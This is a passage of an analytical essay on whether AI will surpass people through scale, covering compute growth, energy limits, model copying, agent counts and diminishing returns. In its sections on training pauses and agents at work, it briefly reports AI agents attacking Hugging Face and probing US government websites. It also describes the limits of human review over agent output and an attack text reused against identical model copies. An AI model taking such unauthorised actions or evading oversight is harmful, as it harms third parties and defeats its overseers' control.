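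Large clusters of chips also take longer to build than small ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites xAI's Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, as exceptionally quick to build, at 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, will take four to five years. Longer construction slows growth if investors want to see results from one cluster before paying for the next. If each cluster is ten times the size of the last, the largest cluster grows tenfold a year when each takes one year to build, but only 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2-fold a year when each takes three.

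Doubling the number of chips does not always double useful compute. As models grow, processors spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Genewein and colleagues list this delay among the things that could slow progress unless engineers find a better hardware design.

None of these shortages rules out rapid growth for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that existing trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy could feasibly continue until 2030. It lists a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The IEA's lower projections describe what it expects to happen, which can be well below what is feasible.

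### The energy limit of ordinary chips

Erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, called Landauer's limit, because erasure turns two possible states into one and the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, some 240 million times that minimum. The gap is still very large after allowing for the many bits that one operation erases.

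Ordinary chips will probably stop improving long before they close it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate where. (CMOS is the standard technology of digital chips.) They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

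The first part is the energy that transistors use to switch on and off. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, at least ten times Landauer's minimum, to keep signals reliable. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during one operation. Ho and colleagues therefore take 30 switches as the minimum, and allow up to 3,000 for control circuits and other overheads. The second part is the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. Thinner wires do little to reduce it, since the capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed in one or two decades.

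Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the range for each quantity and calculated the result many times. Their central estimate is that efficiency can improve about 207-fold over the H100, with an even chance that the limit is lower. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. A 207-fold improvement takes 7.7 doublings, so at that pace ordinary chips would reach the central estimate in the early or mid-2040s.

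The slow doubling of energy efficiency will constrain growth sooner than the limit will. Efficiency rises only 13-fold in ten years, so any hardware growth beyond that needs more electricity. The table's 5,600-fold gain, for spending that grows for only five years, would require about 13,000 GW. That is about 430 times the 30 GW that AI had in late 2025, and more than three times the world's present electricity supply. With level spending, the 58-fold gain would need about 130 GW, which is close to what forecasters expect for 2030. Smaller number formats can save some energy, because a multiplication with half as many bits takes about a quarter as much, but developers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

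Energy efficiency also limits how cheap compute can get. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Chips could therefore become much cheaper before the electricity to run them cost as much as the chips themselves. After that, computing power per dollar could grow only as fast as improvements in efficiency or falling electricity prices allowed.

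The physical limit still leaves much room for gains in energy efficiency. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a 207-fold gain would cut the power needed to match it from 870 watts to about 4, a fifth of what a brain uses. A tenth of the world's present electricity could then run ten times the computation of all human brains. If a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the same electricity would match only a tenth of humanity. Physical limits therefore probably won't prevent computers from exceeding people in total operations, unless the highest estimates of brain compute are right.

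Other kinds of hardware might go further. Ho and colleagues exclude chips that store and process numbers in the same place, as well as reversible ones. A reversible computer never erases anything, so its inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs. An ordinary AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible version has to keep extra bits to tell them apart. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), reversible computing is the only way to get below Landauer's limit, and no known law of classical physics sets a minimum energy for it. But engineers would have to redesign their circuits thoroughly, and there is no commercial reversible processor for AI.

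### Decisions to slow down

People can also choose to stop the growth, and in 2026 some AI companies briefly stopped part of it. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of models meant for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites and reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

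These pauses show that companies can stop, at least after an embarrassing incident. They are weaker evidence about the long-run growth of compute, because chip factories kept working. A developer that stops training for a month ends the month with more chips than it started with. Stopping is also expensive. If a $30,000 chip lasts five years, it loses $500 of its value every month, so a cluster of 100,000 loses $50 million a month, although the owner can recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers.

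Competition gives companies a stronger reason to resume. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases in which it has no significant lead over a competitor, Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Genewein and colleagues describe the same pressure between states, where those that adopt technologies of power tend to survive and expand at the expense of those that refuse. They still consider a deliberate slowdown plausible. A serious accident could make further growth politically or legally impossible even if it remained technically easy, and governments already have tools such as licences and mandatory tests. But they doubt that governments could coordinate internationally.

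Local opposition may limit hardware more than the pauses did. By May 2026, American politicians had proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums on data centres, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That exceeds the capacity of all the world's existing data centres, about 120 GW. Much of the planned capacity might never have been built anyway, since developers announce far more than they finish, and a company blocked in Ohio can build elsewhere. A lasting limit on world compute would require restrictions on chip production or agreement among the few countries able to host data centres on that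 scale.

### Growth that need only last long enough

A defender of the argument from scale can accept that growth will end and reply that it only has to last until machines surpass people. The reply is logically sound, and it holds up surprisingly well even if spending stops growing. Suppose that effective compute must still grow F-fold and that it multiplies by g each year. The wait is then log(F) / log(g) years. A thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years if all three factors keep growing and 4.6 years if spending stays level. A billionfold increase takes 8.6 and 13.8 years, respectively. Whatever F is, level spending lengthens the wait by about 60 percent.

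However, the calculation depends on the threefold gain from algorithms. If hardware per dollar were the only source of growth, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years and a millionfold increase would take 34, well after ordinary chips would probably reach their efficiency limit. Another problem is that the algorithm factor measures the reduction in compute needed to repeat a result that machines have already achieved, whereas the reply requires a new result. More advanced systems may need enough additional compute to cancel out that reduction.

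Funding must also last until machines surpass people. Investors will pay for each larger generation only if they expect the AI to earn the money back, so machines must succeed commercially well before they are as able as people. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that if AI has no transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding will fall behind its present pace. Repeating this decade's growth in the compute used for models' initial training would then take until about 2050. On that view, machines that just miss the required level around 2030 could take decades more to reach it.

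Spending on chips also has to continue after machines are ahead. If chips last about five years, their owners have to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the stock from shrinking.

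## What copying, speed and shared learning add

When a company replaces worn-out chips, the models that ran on them continue unchanged on the new ones, whereas what a person has learned disappears when their brain dies, except for what they taught or wrote down. In 1951, Turing counted freedom from death among the advantages of machines, and Genewein and colleagues give a longer list. A digital system can take in, process and put out information faster than a brain and hold more of it in working memory. Its operators can move it between computers and copy it exactly, and the copies can share what they learn.

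The six advantages matter to the argument from scale because they all grow with hardware. Faster computers help people too, but they don't make people read or type any faster.

### Copying and moving between machines

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which a network link carrying 100 gigabits a second can transfer in under three minutes. The receiving computer then has the result of months of training, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school.

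A copy can include memories as well as training. If an instance has spent a day reading a company's software, the computer holds the results as data, so an operator can duplicate the instance and give each duplicate a different fault to repair. The operator can also save it, switch it off and resume it a year later. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to train specialists on many simulated lifetimes of experience, start large numbers of them when demand rises and halt them when it falls. Owners could also keep the versions that serve them best and delete the others.

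Exact copying requires hardware that uses a lot of energy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, points out that digital chips need a lot of power and precise manufacturing so that the same program gives the same result on any of them. Analog hardware, which calculates with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, could use very little power by exploiting the peculiarities of each device, but weights that suit one device would not suit another. Hinton calls such computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

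Brains are mortal in this sense. A brain runs on 20 watts and nobody can copy it, and these two facts may have the same cause. If so, chips use more energy partly because what runs on them can be copied. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton recalls that he was trying to run language models on analog hardware, using 30 watts instead of megawatts, when he concluded that the digital approach was better. He had believed for 50 years that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain.

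### Speed and working memory

Extra hardware can let a model try many answers at once or run a single line of reasoning faster. The second is harder because a language model writes one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Two computers therefore can't write the two halves of a sentence at the same time.

To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Several chips can speed this up by dividing the weights between them. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes, and eight H100 chips can together read about 27 terabytes a second. Reading all the weights therefore takes them about 5 milliseconds, which limits them to at most 190 tokens a second, about 70 times as fast as an expert typist. Doubling the number of chips would at best double the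 speed, and the chips would lose more time exchanging intermediate results.

Working memory differs even more. Epoch AI assumes an agent workload that keeps 262,000 tokens of earlier text available, about as much as two long novels. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that the record holder in one memory contest memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since 262,000 tokens of English contain roughly a million bits, memorising that much at the record holder's pace would take more than two days without a break.

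### How copies average what they learn

During training, a program measures how wrong the model's predictions are with a single number, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The resulting list, with one entry per weight, is called the gradient. Suppose that K copies with identical weights w each process a different batch of text, and that copy k obtains the gradient g_k. The computers average the gradients and apply the same correction to every copy:

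w_new = w − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K) / K,

where η is a small step size. If one copy's batch favours raising a certain weight by 0.3 and another's favours lowering it by 0.1, both copies raise it by 0.1. They are still identical afterwards and can repeat the process with new text. When the batches are equally large, the average is exactly the gradient that one copy would have obtained from all K batches together. Each copy thus learns from text that only the others have processed.

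Hinton thinks this explains how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People can't average their synapses, because no two brains have the same wiring. Instead, a teacher produces sentences, and the pupil's brain has to change until it could produce them too.

Averaging only works for copies of the same model. Two networks trained separately may store the same skill in different weights, and the average of the two may have no skill at all. Even with copies of the same model, random errors in the average shrink only with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies make each correction only ten times as precise. Past a certain point, developers gain more from taking more training steps than from adding copies.

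Networks that differ can still learn from each other's outputs, as people do. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process", but it can work well between networks. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which he wrote with two colleagues, describes a large network that learned to recognise handwritten digits and made 67 errors on a standard test. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned only from the correct answers, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs.

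Those outputs consisted of a probability for each of the ten digits, so they also indicated which wrong digits an image resembled. Hinton and his colleagues made the small probabilities more visible by dividing the network's raw scores, z, by a "temperature" of 20:

p_i = e^(z_i/20) / (e^(z_0/20) + … + e^(z_9/20)).

The division raises the probability of a digit whose score is 6 below the highest from about 1/400 of the top digit's probability to about three quarters of it. A human teacher can't supply a list of such probabilities for every judgement, and no human pupil could work through 60,000 of these lists in an afternoon.

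### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister have estimated how slow the human channel is. An expert typist copies two words a second. English words average about five characters, and because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when they copy random letters, so finger speed is not the main limit. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10 bits a second. Some activities are faster, including reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so 10 is a rough typical value.

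The estimate excludes most of what a brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses, and not how hard they press it. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister say the hundred-million-fold reduction from the senses to behaviour remains largely unexplained.

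Storage probably doesn't limit a person's learning. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound on the brain's capacity of about 5 × 10^14 bits (10^14 synapses times 5 bits each), about 30 times what a trillion 16-bit weights can hold. At 10 bits a second, filling the brain's capacity would take more than a million years.

In the Digital Watch transcript, Hinton says that identical copies of a model can share information "with a bandwidth of trillions of bits". That figure is right for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, since one gradient contains 16 trillion bits. A person conveying 10 bits a second would need about 50,000 years to send that many. But much of a gradient is noise, which Zheng and Meister exclude when they measure the human rate.

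A fairer comparison uses the text that goes in. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 5.6 × 10^13 bits at one bit per character. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 80 years would take in 1.7 × 10^10 bits. The training text therefore amounts to about 3,300 lifetimes of human intake, which agrees with Hinton's "thousands of times".

All the world's people together take in thousands of times more information per second than a cluster that works through those tokens in 100 days, but they have no quick way to combine it. Over the centuries they have combined a good deal of it by writing it down, and their writing makes up most of what the models learn from. To go much further, the copies will need experience of their own. Recordings of others' experience may not be enough, since Genewein and colleagues note that observing another system's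 decisions does not always reveal what caused what. For instance, a silent film of a driver who brakes on hearing a siren is misleading because it leaves out the cause.

Some people hope that brain implants will remove the human disadvantage in communication speed. Zheng and Meister are sceptical, suggesting half in jest that typing through an implant with a huge number of electrodes might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, sees a benefit in communicating slowly. He argues that because people can exchange so little information, they have to form abstract models of the world and of one another, which machines that exchange far more may never need to do. Machines learn some of these abstractions from human writing, but it is unclear whether they learn enough.

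### How many instances the training hardware can run

A cluster that has trained a model can run a great many copies of it as soon as training ends. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and T the training time in seconds. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token: 2N for the prediction and another 4N to work out the gradient. The whole training run therefore takes 6ND operations, and a cluster that completes it in time T runs at 6ND / T operations a second. Dividing by the cost of a token gives the rate at which the same cluster can write:

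(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T tokens per second.

The number of copies a training cluster can run does not depend on the size of the model it trained. A model ten times as large needs a cluster ten times as fast to train on the same text in the same time, but each copy also takes ten times as much computation to run.

With D = 15 trillion tokens and T = 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the result is 5.2 million tokens a second, enough to run 520,000 instances at 10 tokens a second each. Each instance writes nearly four times as fast as an expert typist, so the cluster produces as many words as about two million typists working around the clock. Word count is a poor measure of work, though, since a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a short answer.

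Real clusters run fewer instances than this, mainly because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently than training does. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only about 1.7 × 10^12 such numbers a second from memory. Each weight is used in two operations per token, so a chip serving a single instance would use about 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Operators use more of that capacity by serving hundreds of instances together, so that each weight is read once for all of them. Requests also arrive unevenly, and some chips are always idle or under repair.

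Long contexts make the problem worse. An instance has to keep intermediate results in memory for every token in its context, and instances with different texts cannot share these results as they share the weights. In Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, the results take up about a third of a megabyte per token. An instance with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 42 gigabytes for them, over half the memory of an H100, so one chip cannot hold hundreds of such instances. If generation were only a tenth as efficient as training, the cluster would run 52,000 instances, which is still comparable to the workforce of a large company.

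The number of instances can also rise quickly without more spending. At the cautious fourfold yearly gain from the last section, a budget that pays for 520,000 instances would in seven years pay for more instances than there are people. Computers would then win by abundance, but the instances would be old models, and owners may prefer to use their hardware for newer models or for research.

### Agents at work in 2026

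Companies already run agents in numbers close to those in these calculations. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. That figure excludes customers' use of Claude. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds.

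The figure does not mean that Anthropic gained the equivalent of 30,000 researchers. According to Anthropic, Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area of research the company measured, and many of the agents may have been doing small parts of one person's job.

Deployed agents do not usually average gradients, because companies normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. An agent that discovers something useful has to write it down for the others, and the discovery enters the weights only if developers include it in later training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some 1,200 agents had communicated with one another in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents can communicate on that scale without shared learning in Hinton's sense. They can read each other's messages far faster than people could, but text still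 carries much less information than a gradient.

### The costs of sameness

Identical copies tend to make identical mistakes. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of them is right about 98 percent of the time. If 101 copies always give the same answer, their majority is right 60 percent of the time, like any one of them. Real copies fall in between, because random choices and different instructions vary their answers. When the errors of any two instances have a correlation of ρ, averaging n numerical estimates is as good as averaging

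n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, all 520,000 instances together are worth about ten independent advisers. Kokotajlo's practice of counting a million copies as one mind therefore makes some sense for matters of judgement. It makes less sense for labour, since a million copies can still repair a million different faults.

Running many identical copies of a model also helps attackers. Someone who finds a text that tricks one copy into revealing passwords can use it against all the others, and can test it first on their own copy. Similarly, Irish farmers in the 1840s relied heavily on one variety of potato, which they grew from pieces of earlier tubers, so the plants were clones and a single blight destroyed most of the crop. Unlike those farmers, AI developers can correct a weakness once and install the new version everywhere.

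Using many different models would reduce both problems. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear what societies of advanced AIs would look like, but they mention a market of very diverse systems and a collective of near-identical ones as possibilities. However, the more the models differ, the less they can learn by averaging gradients. They would have to learn from one another's outputs instead, and would lose part of the advantage that Hinton finds so impressive.

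Large groups also have to spend effort on coordination. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about 720,000 for 1,200 agents and 450 million for 30,000. If each agent writes a 100-token report every hour and reads everyone else's, each has to read about 120,000 tokens an hour in a group of 1,200 and 3 million in a group of 30,000. The latter is more than ten times the 262,000 tokens in Epoch AI's workload. The larger group then needs summaries, departments and managers, much as a company does, and every summary leaves something out. How much extra agents help depends heavily on how well the work divides into separate parts.

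Human supervision is another limit. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. Checking what the agents produce takes longer. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, review by human programmers became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Doubling the number of agents then mostly lengthens the review queue, unless the company lets them approve each other's work. Copies of one model are badly suited to that because they share the same weights and are likely to miss the same errors.

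## How much ability more computation buys

The argument from scale can survive some wasted hardware, as when a review queue grows with every new agent. But its third premise is that ability rises with compute, and the argument's strength depends on how steeply it rises. If every small improvement takes ten times as much computation as the one before, machines could have a thousand times the compute of brains and still be only slightly better at most things. Evidence about this rate is relevant to winning by performance, but it cannot show who keeps a job or who is in charge.

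### The bitter lesson

The best-known defence of the premise is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton finds that, over 70 years of AI, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into programs. These programs improved for a while and then stalled, and simpler methods that made better use of faster computers overtook them. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In chess, deep search beat attempts to imitate how strong players think. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as compute grows. He calls the lesson bitter because it was unwelcome to people who had spent their careers building human knowledge into programs.

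Exhaustive search alone cannot look far ahead in chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking d half-moves ahead (one move by one player each) means examining 35^d positions. For ten half-moves that is about 3 × 10^15, and a computer 1,000 times as fast can look only two half-moves further. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a line of play as soon as it is provably worse than one already found. At best, this cuts the number to 35^(d/2), or about 50 million positions for ten half-moves. If computing power per dollar grew at its historical rate of 1.5-fold a year, it would take 44 years to give the same gain.

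Genewein and colleagues argue, against a simple reading of Sutton, that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every domain except toy problems. They say the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for instance with learned estimates of which moves are promising. Sutton could accept that, since pruning and learned estimates are general methods too. But it means that extra compute raises ability only for someone who already has a method that can use it.

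### Exponential input for steady gains

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso tried to measure how much hardware contributed to progress in chess, Go and three economically important fields: weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They compared performance in each over time with the computing power used. Computing power statistically explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field. In all five, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce roughly linear gains. Software and data also improved over those years, so some of the improvement attributed to hardware may be due to them. The overall pattern still agrees with what AI developers find when they deliberately vary compute.

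They describe their findings with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) to the resources used in training. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss L fell with training compute C approximately as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The table starts from an invented loss of 2 and converts each loss L into e^(−L), the probability the model typically gives to the actual next token.

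| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 times | 1.78 | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.00 | 37% |

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws attention to the last row, where each halving of the error takes a million times as much compute. The law has held over many orders of magnitude, but Ord calls it "a pretty bad scaling relationship". The improvement must also stop somewhere, because nobody could predict every word of a text they had never seen. Later scaling laws include a minimum loss for this reason.

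If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a millionfold increase takes six years. At the cautious fourfold rate, it takes ten. Exponential growth in compute can therefore sustain steady progress on such a curve, but progress from this source nearly stops when compute levels off.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, however, and small reductions in error can make a large difference in long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the job 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Someone who tests only whether the whole job succeeds will see an ability appear suddenly, even though each step improved gradually. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses that attribute at least some of AI's apparent leaps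 to this kind of scoring.

Ord applied the same reasoning to AI agents in 2025. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, halving that chance doubles the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would take, and found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On Ord's model, the failure rate must therefore have halved every seven months, whereas under the scaling law, loss halves only once in six years if computation grows tenfold each year. Most of the difference presumably comes from things the law leaves out, such as training on the tasks themselves, letting models reason at length and giving them tools.

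The law also depends on developers having enough data. DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed larger models trained on too little text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. A more promising approach is to use extra compute to improve the outputs before training the next model on them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, improved this way. It searched for moves better than its first choice, then learned to pick those moves without searching. But games have clear winners, and it is harder to tell whether a business plan or a theory of history has improved.

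Some abilities may be out of reach of scaling altogether. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it limited to pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Nobody can run this experiment, because people before Newton did not write trillions of words. It is also a hard test, since no single person went from pre-Newtonian physics to general relativity. Even if the hypothesis is right about single models, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of them might still get well beyond human level.

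### Many instances and one better mind

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. They had a day for each move and advice from strong young players. They played far better than most of them could have alone, but lost after 62 moves. The result is a reason not to assume that enough instances of a mediocre system add up to an excellent one.

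Checking 10,000 contracts, by contrast, divides into 10,000 separate jobs, and twice as many agents will finish in about half the time. Most projects also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, N workers speed up the whole by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, the serial part of a task, which cannot be divided among agents, limits how much faster more agents can finish it. If 90% of the work can be divided, 100 agents finish 9.2 times as fast as one, and half a million finish almost 10 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people who work with AI and argues that the serial part is human thought about whatever is new in the task. Agents can take on more routine work in the same time, but they cannot shorten that part. According to *Model-Native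 Computing Architecture* (2026), real teams do worse than the formula predicts because agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is less precise than the signals that processors exchange.

Working faster is different from solving problems that one agent could not solve at all. The simplest way to use many agents on a hard problem is to let each try separately and keep the best result. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 percent, this chance is 63 percent with 100 attempts and 99 percent with 500. When p is one in a billion, the 520,000 instances from the last section have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The method also requires a way to recognise the right answer. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, but nothing comparable exists for most legal or political advice.

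*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the returns to computation by rating solutions on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The best of ten independent attempts beats one further attempt ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so every tenfold increase in independent attempts adds 400 points. An agent that builds on its earlier work should improve faster than this. Across four benchmarks and four agent systems, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, agents kept improving, but eventually gained no faster than repeated independent attempts would. The rating measures only how often the larger budget produces the better solution, so the margin may be tiny.

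Agents that talk to each other do somewhat better than agents that work alone. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that 20 separate agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Teams levelled off more slowly, and between 10 and 20 agents, each additional one raised the score by 1.27 percent in teams and by 0.64 percent when agents worked alone. With 100 agents in total, several medium-sized teams did better than one big team or 100 separate agents. At equal cost, teams of ten agents running a small model with 27 billion weights also overtook agents running a leading OpenAI model. This is some of the better evidence that using more agents can make up for using a weaker model, though it comes from tasks with a score that agents could try to raise.

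Kim and colleagues tested the effect of organisation more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, from agents that never communicated to groups with a coordinator. They tested 180 combinations across three families of models and four benchmarks, and gave every arrangement the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, where agents could examine revenues, costs and markets separately, a coordinated team scored 81 percent higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than one agent. With a fixed budget, tokens that agents use for messages are not available for reasoning.

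Kim and colleagues also found that using a team helped little or hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of a task. This is a problem for the argument from scale, because it suggests that better models benefit less from additional agents. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that adding agents first reduces the tokens each one uses and then increases them, as coordination overhead comes to dominate.

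Some of these losses may be out of date. Kim and colleagues tested teams designed by people and made up of models with little or no training in working together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue objectives together. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches managers says he had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents much as they build companies. He now thinks he overlooked the bitter lesson, because the models learned to organise the work themselves.

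OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is the most impressive case so far. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. It is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups, and that nobody tried the problem with a single agent. The largest fixed-size teams it cites had up to 100 Claude agents working on 24-hour tasks. Their scores rose with team size, but by less and less.

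The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes from results like these that more agents mainly buy speed. He finds logarithmic returns or worse in the clearest evidence from larger teams, and doubts that even a billion copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Extending a curve from 100 agents to a billion is a big step, as he half concedes when he wishes for more data. *AIRA_2* shows how much such a step can depend on the formula. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes the scores of agents doing AI research as

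P = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1),

where N is the number of agents, t is the time they work, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. Once βN is large, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to g. But P approaches 100 percent as N grows without limit, because the researchers required that of any formula they would accept. A formula with a lower ceiling might fit small teams just as well and give a very different answer for a billion agents.

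### Larger brains

An African elephant has about 260 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but it is not three times as intelligent. Roth's measure, however, counts only the neurons in the cortex, of which the elephant has about 6 billion and a human 16 billion. The long-finned pilot whale is harder to explain. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that it has some 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part that makes up most of the human cortex. Roth's measure also includes the speed of signals between neurons, which might explain why the whales do not outperform people. If it doesn't, the comparison suggests that the arrangement of neurons, or the life an animal leads, can matter more than having twice as many.

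The essayist Gwern Branwen uses animals to make almost the opposite point in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it would be odd to call it 284 times as intelligent. A cat has eleven times as many as a mouse and is not obviously eleven times as good at anything. Returns to neurons therefore seem to diminish as brains get larger. Yet humans, with two to four times as many neurons as other great apes, remade the planet. Perhaps that modest increase was enough for language, which then let people accumulate knowledge without their brains growing further. In that case, much of the human advantage came from culture, and AI models have already acquired a large part of that culture by training on human writing.

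### Problems that grow exponentially harder

Some critics think mathematics rules out large gains from compute. A salesman who has to visit n cities and return home has (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, which is 181,440 for 10 cities and about 6 × 10^16 for 20. The best general methods that guarantee the shortest route are much quicker than listing them all, but their worst-case running time still roughly doubles with each added city, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities. Many problems in planning, design and logic are at least as hard, so an AI with vastly more compute than people might solve only slightly larger ones.

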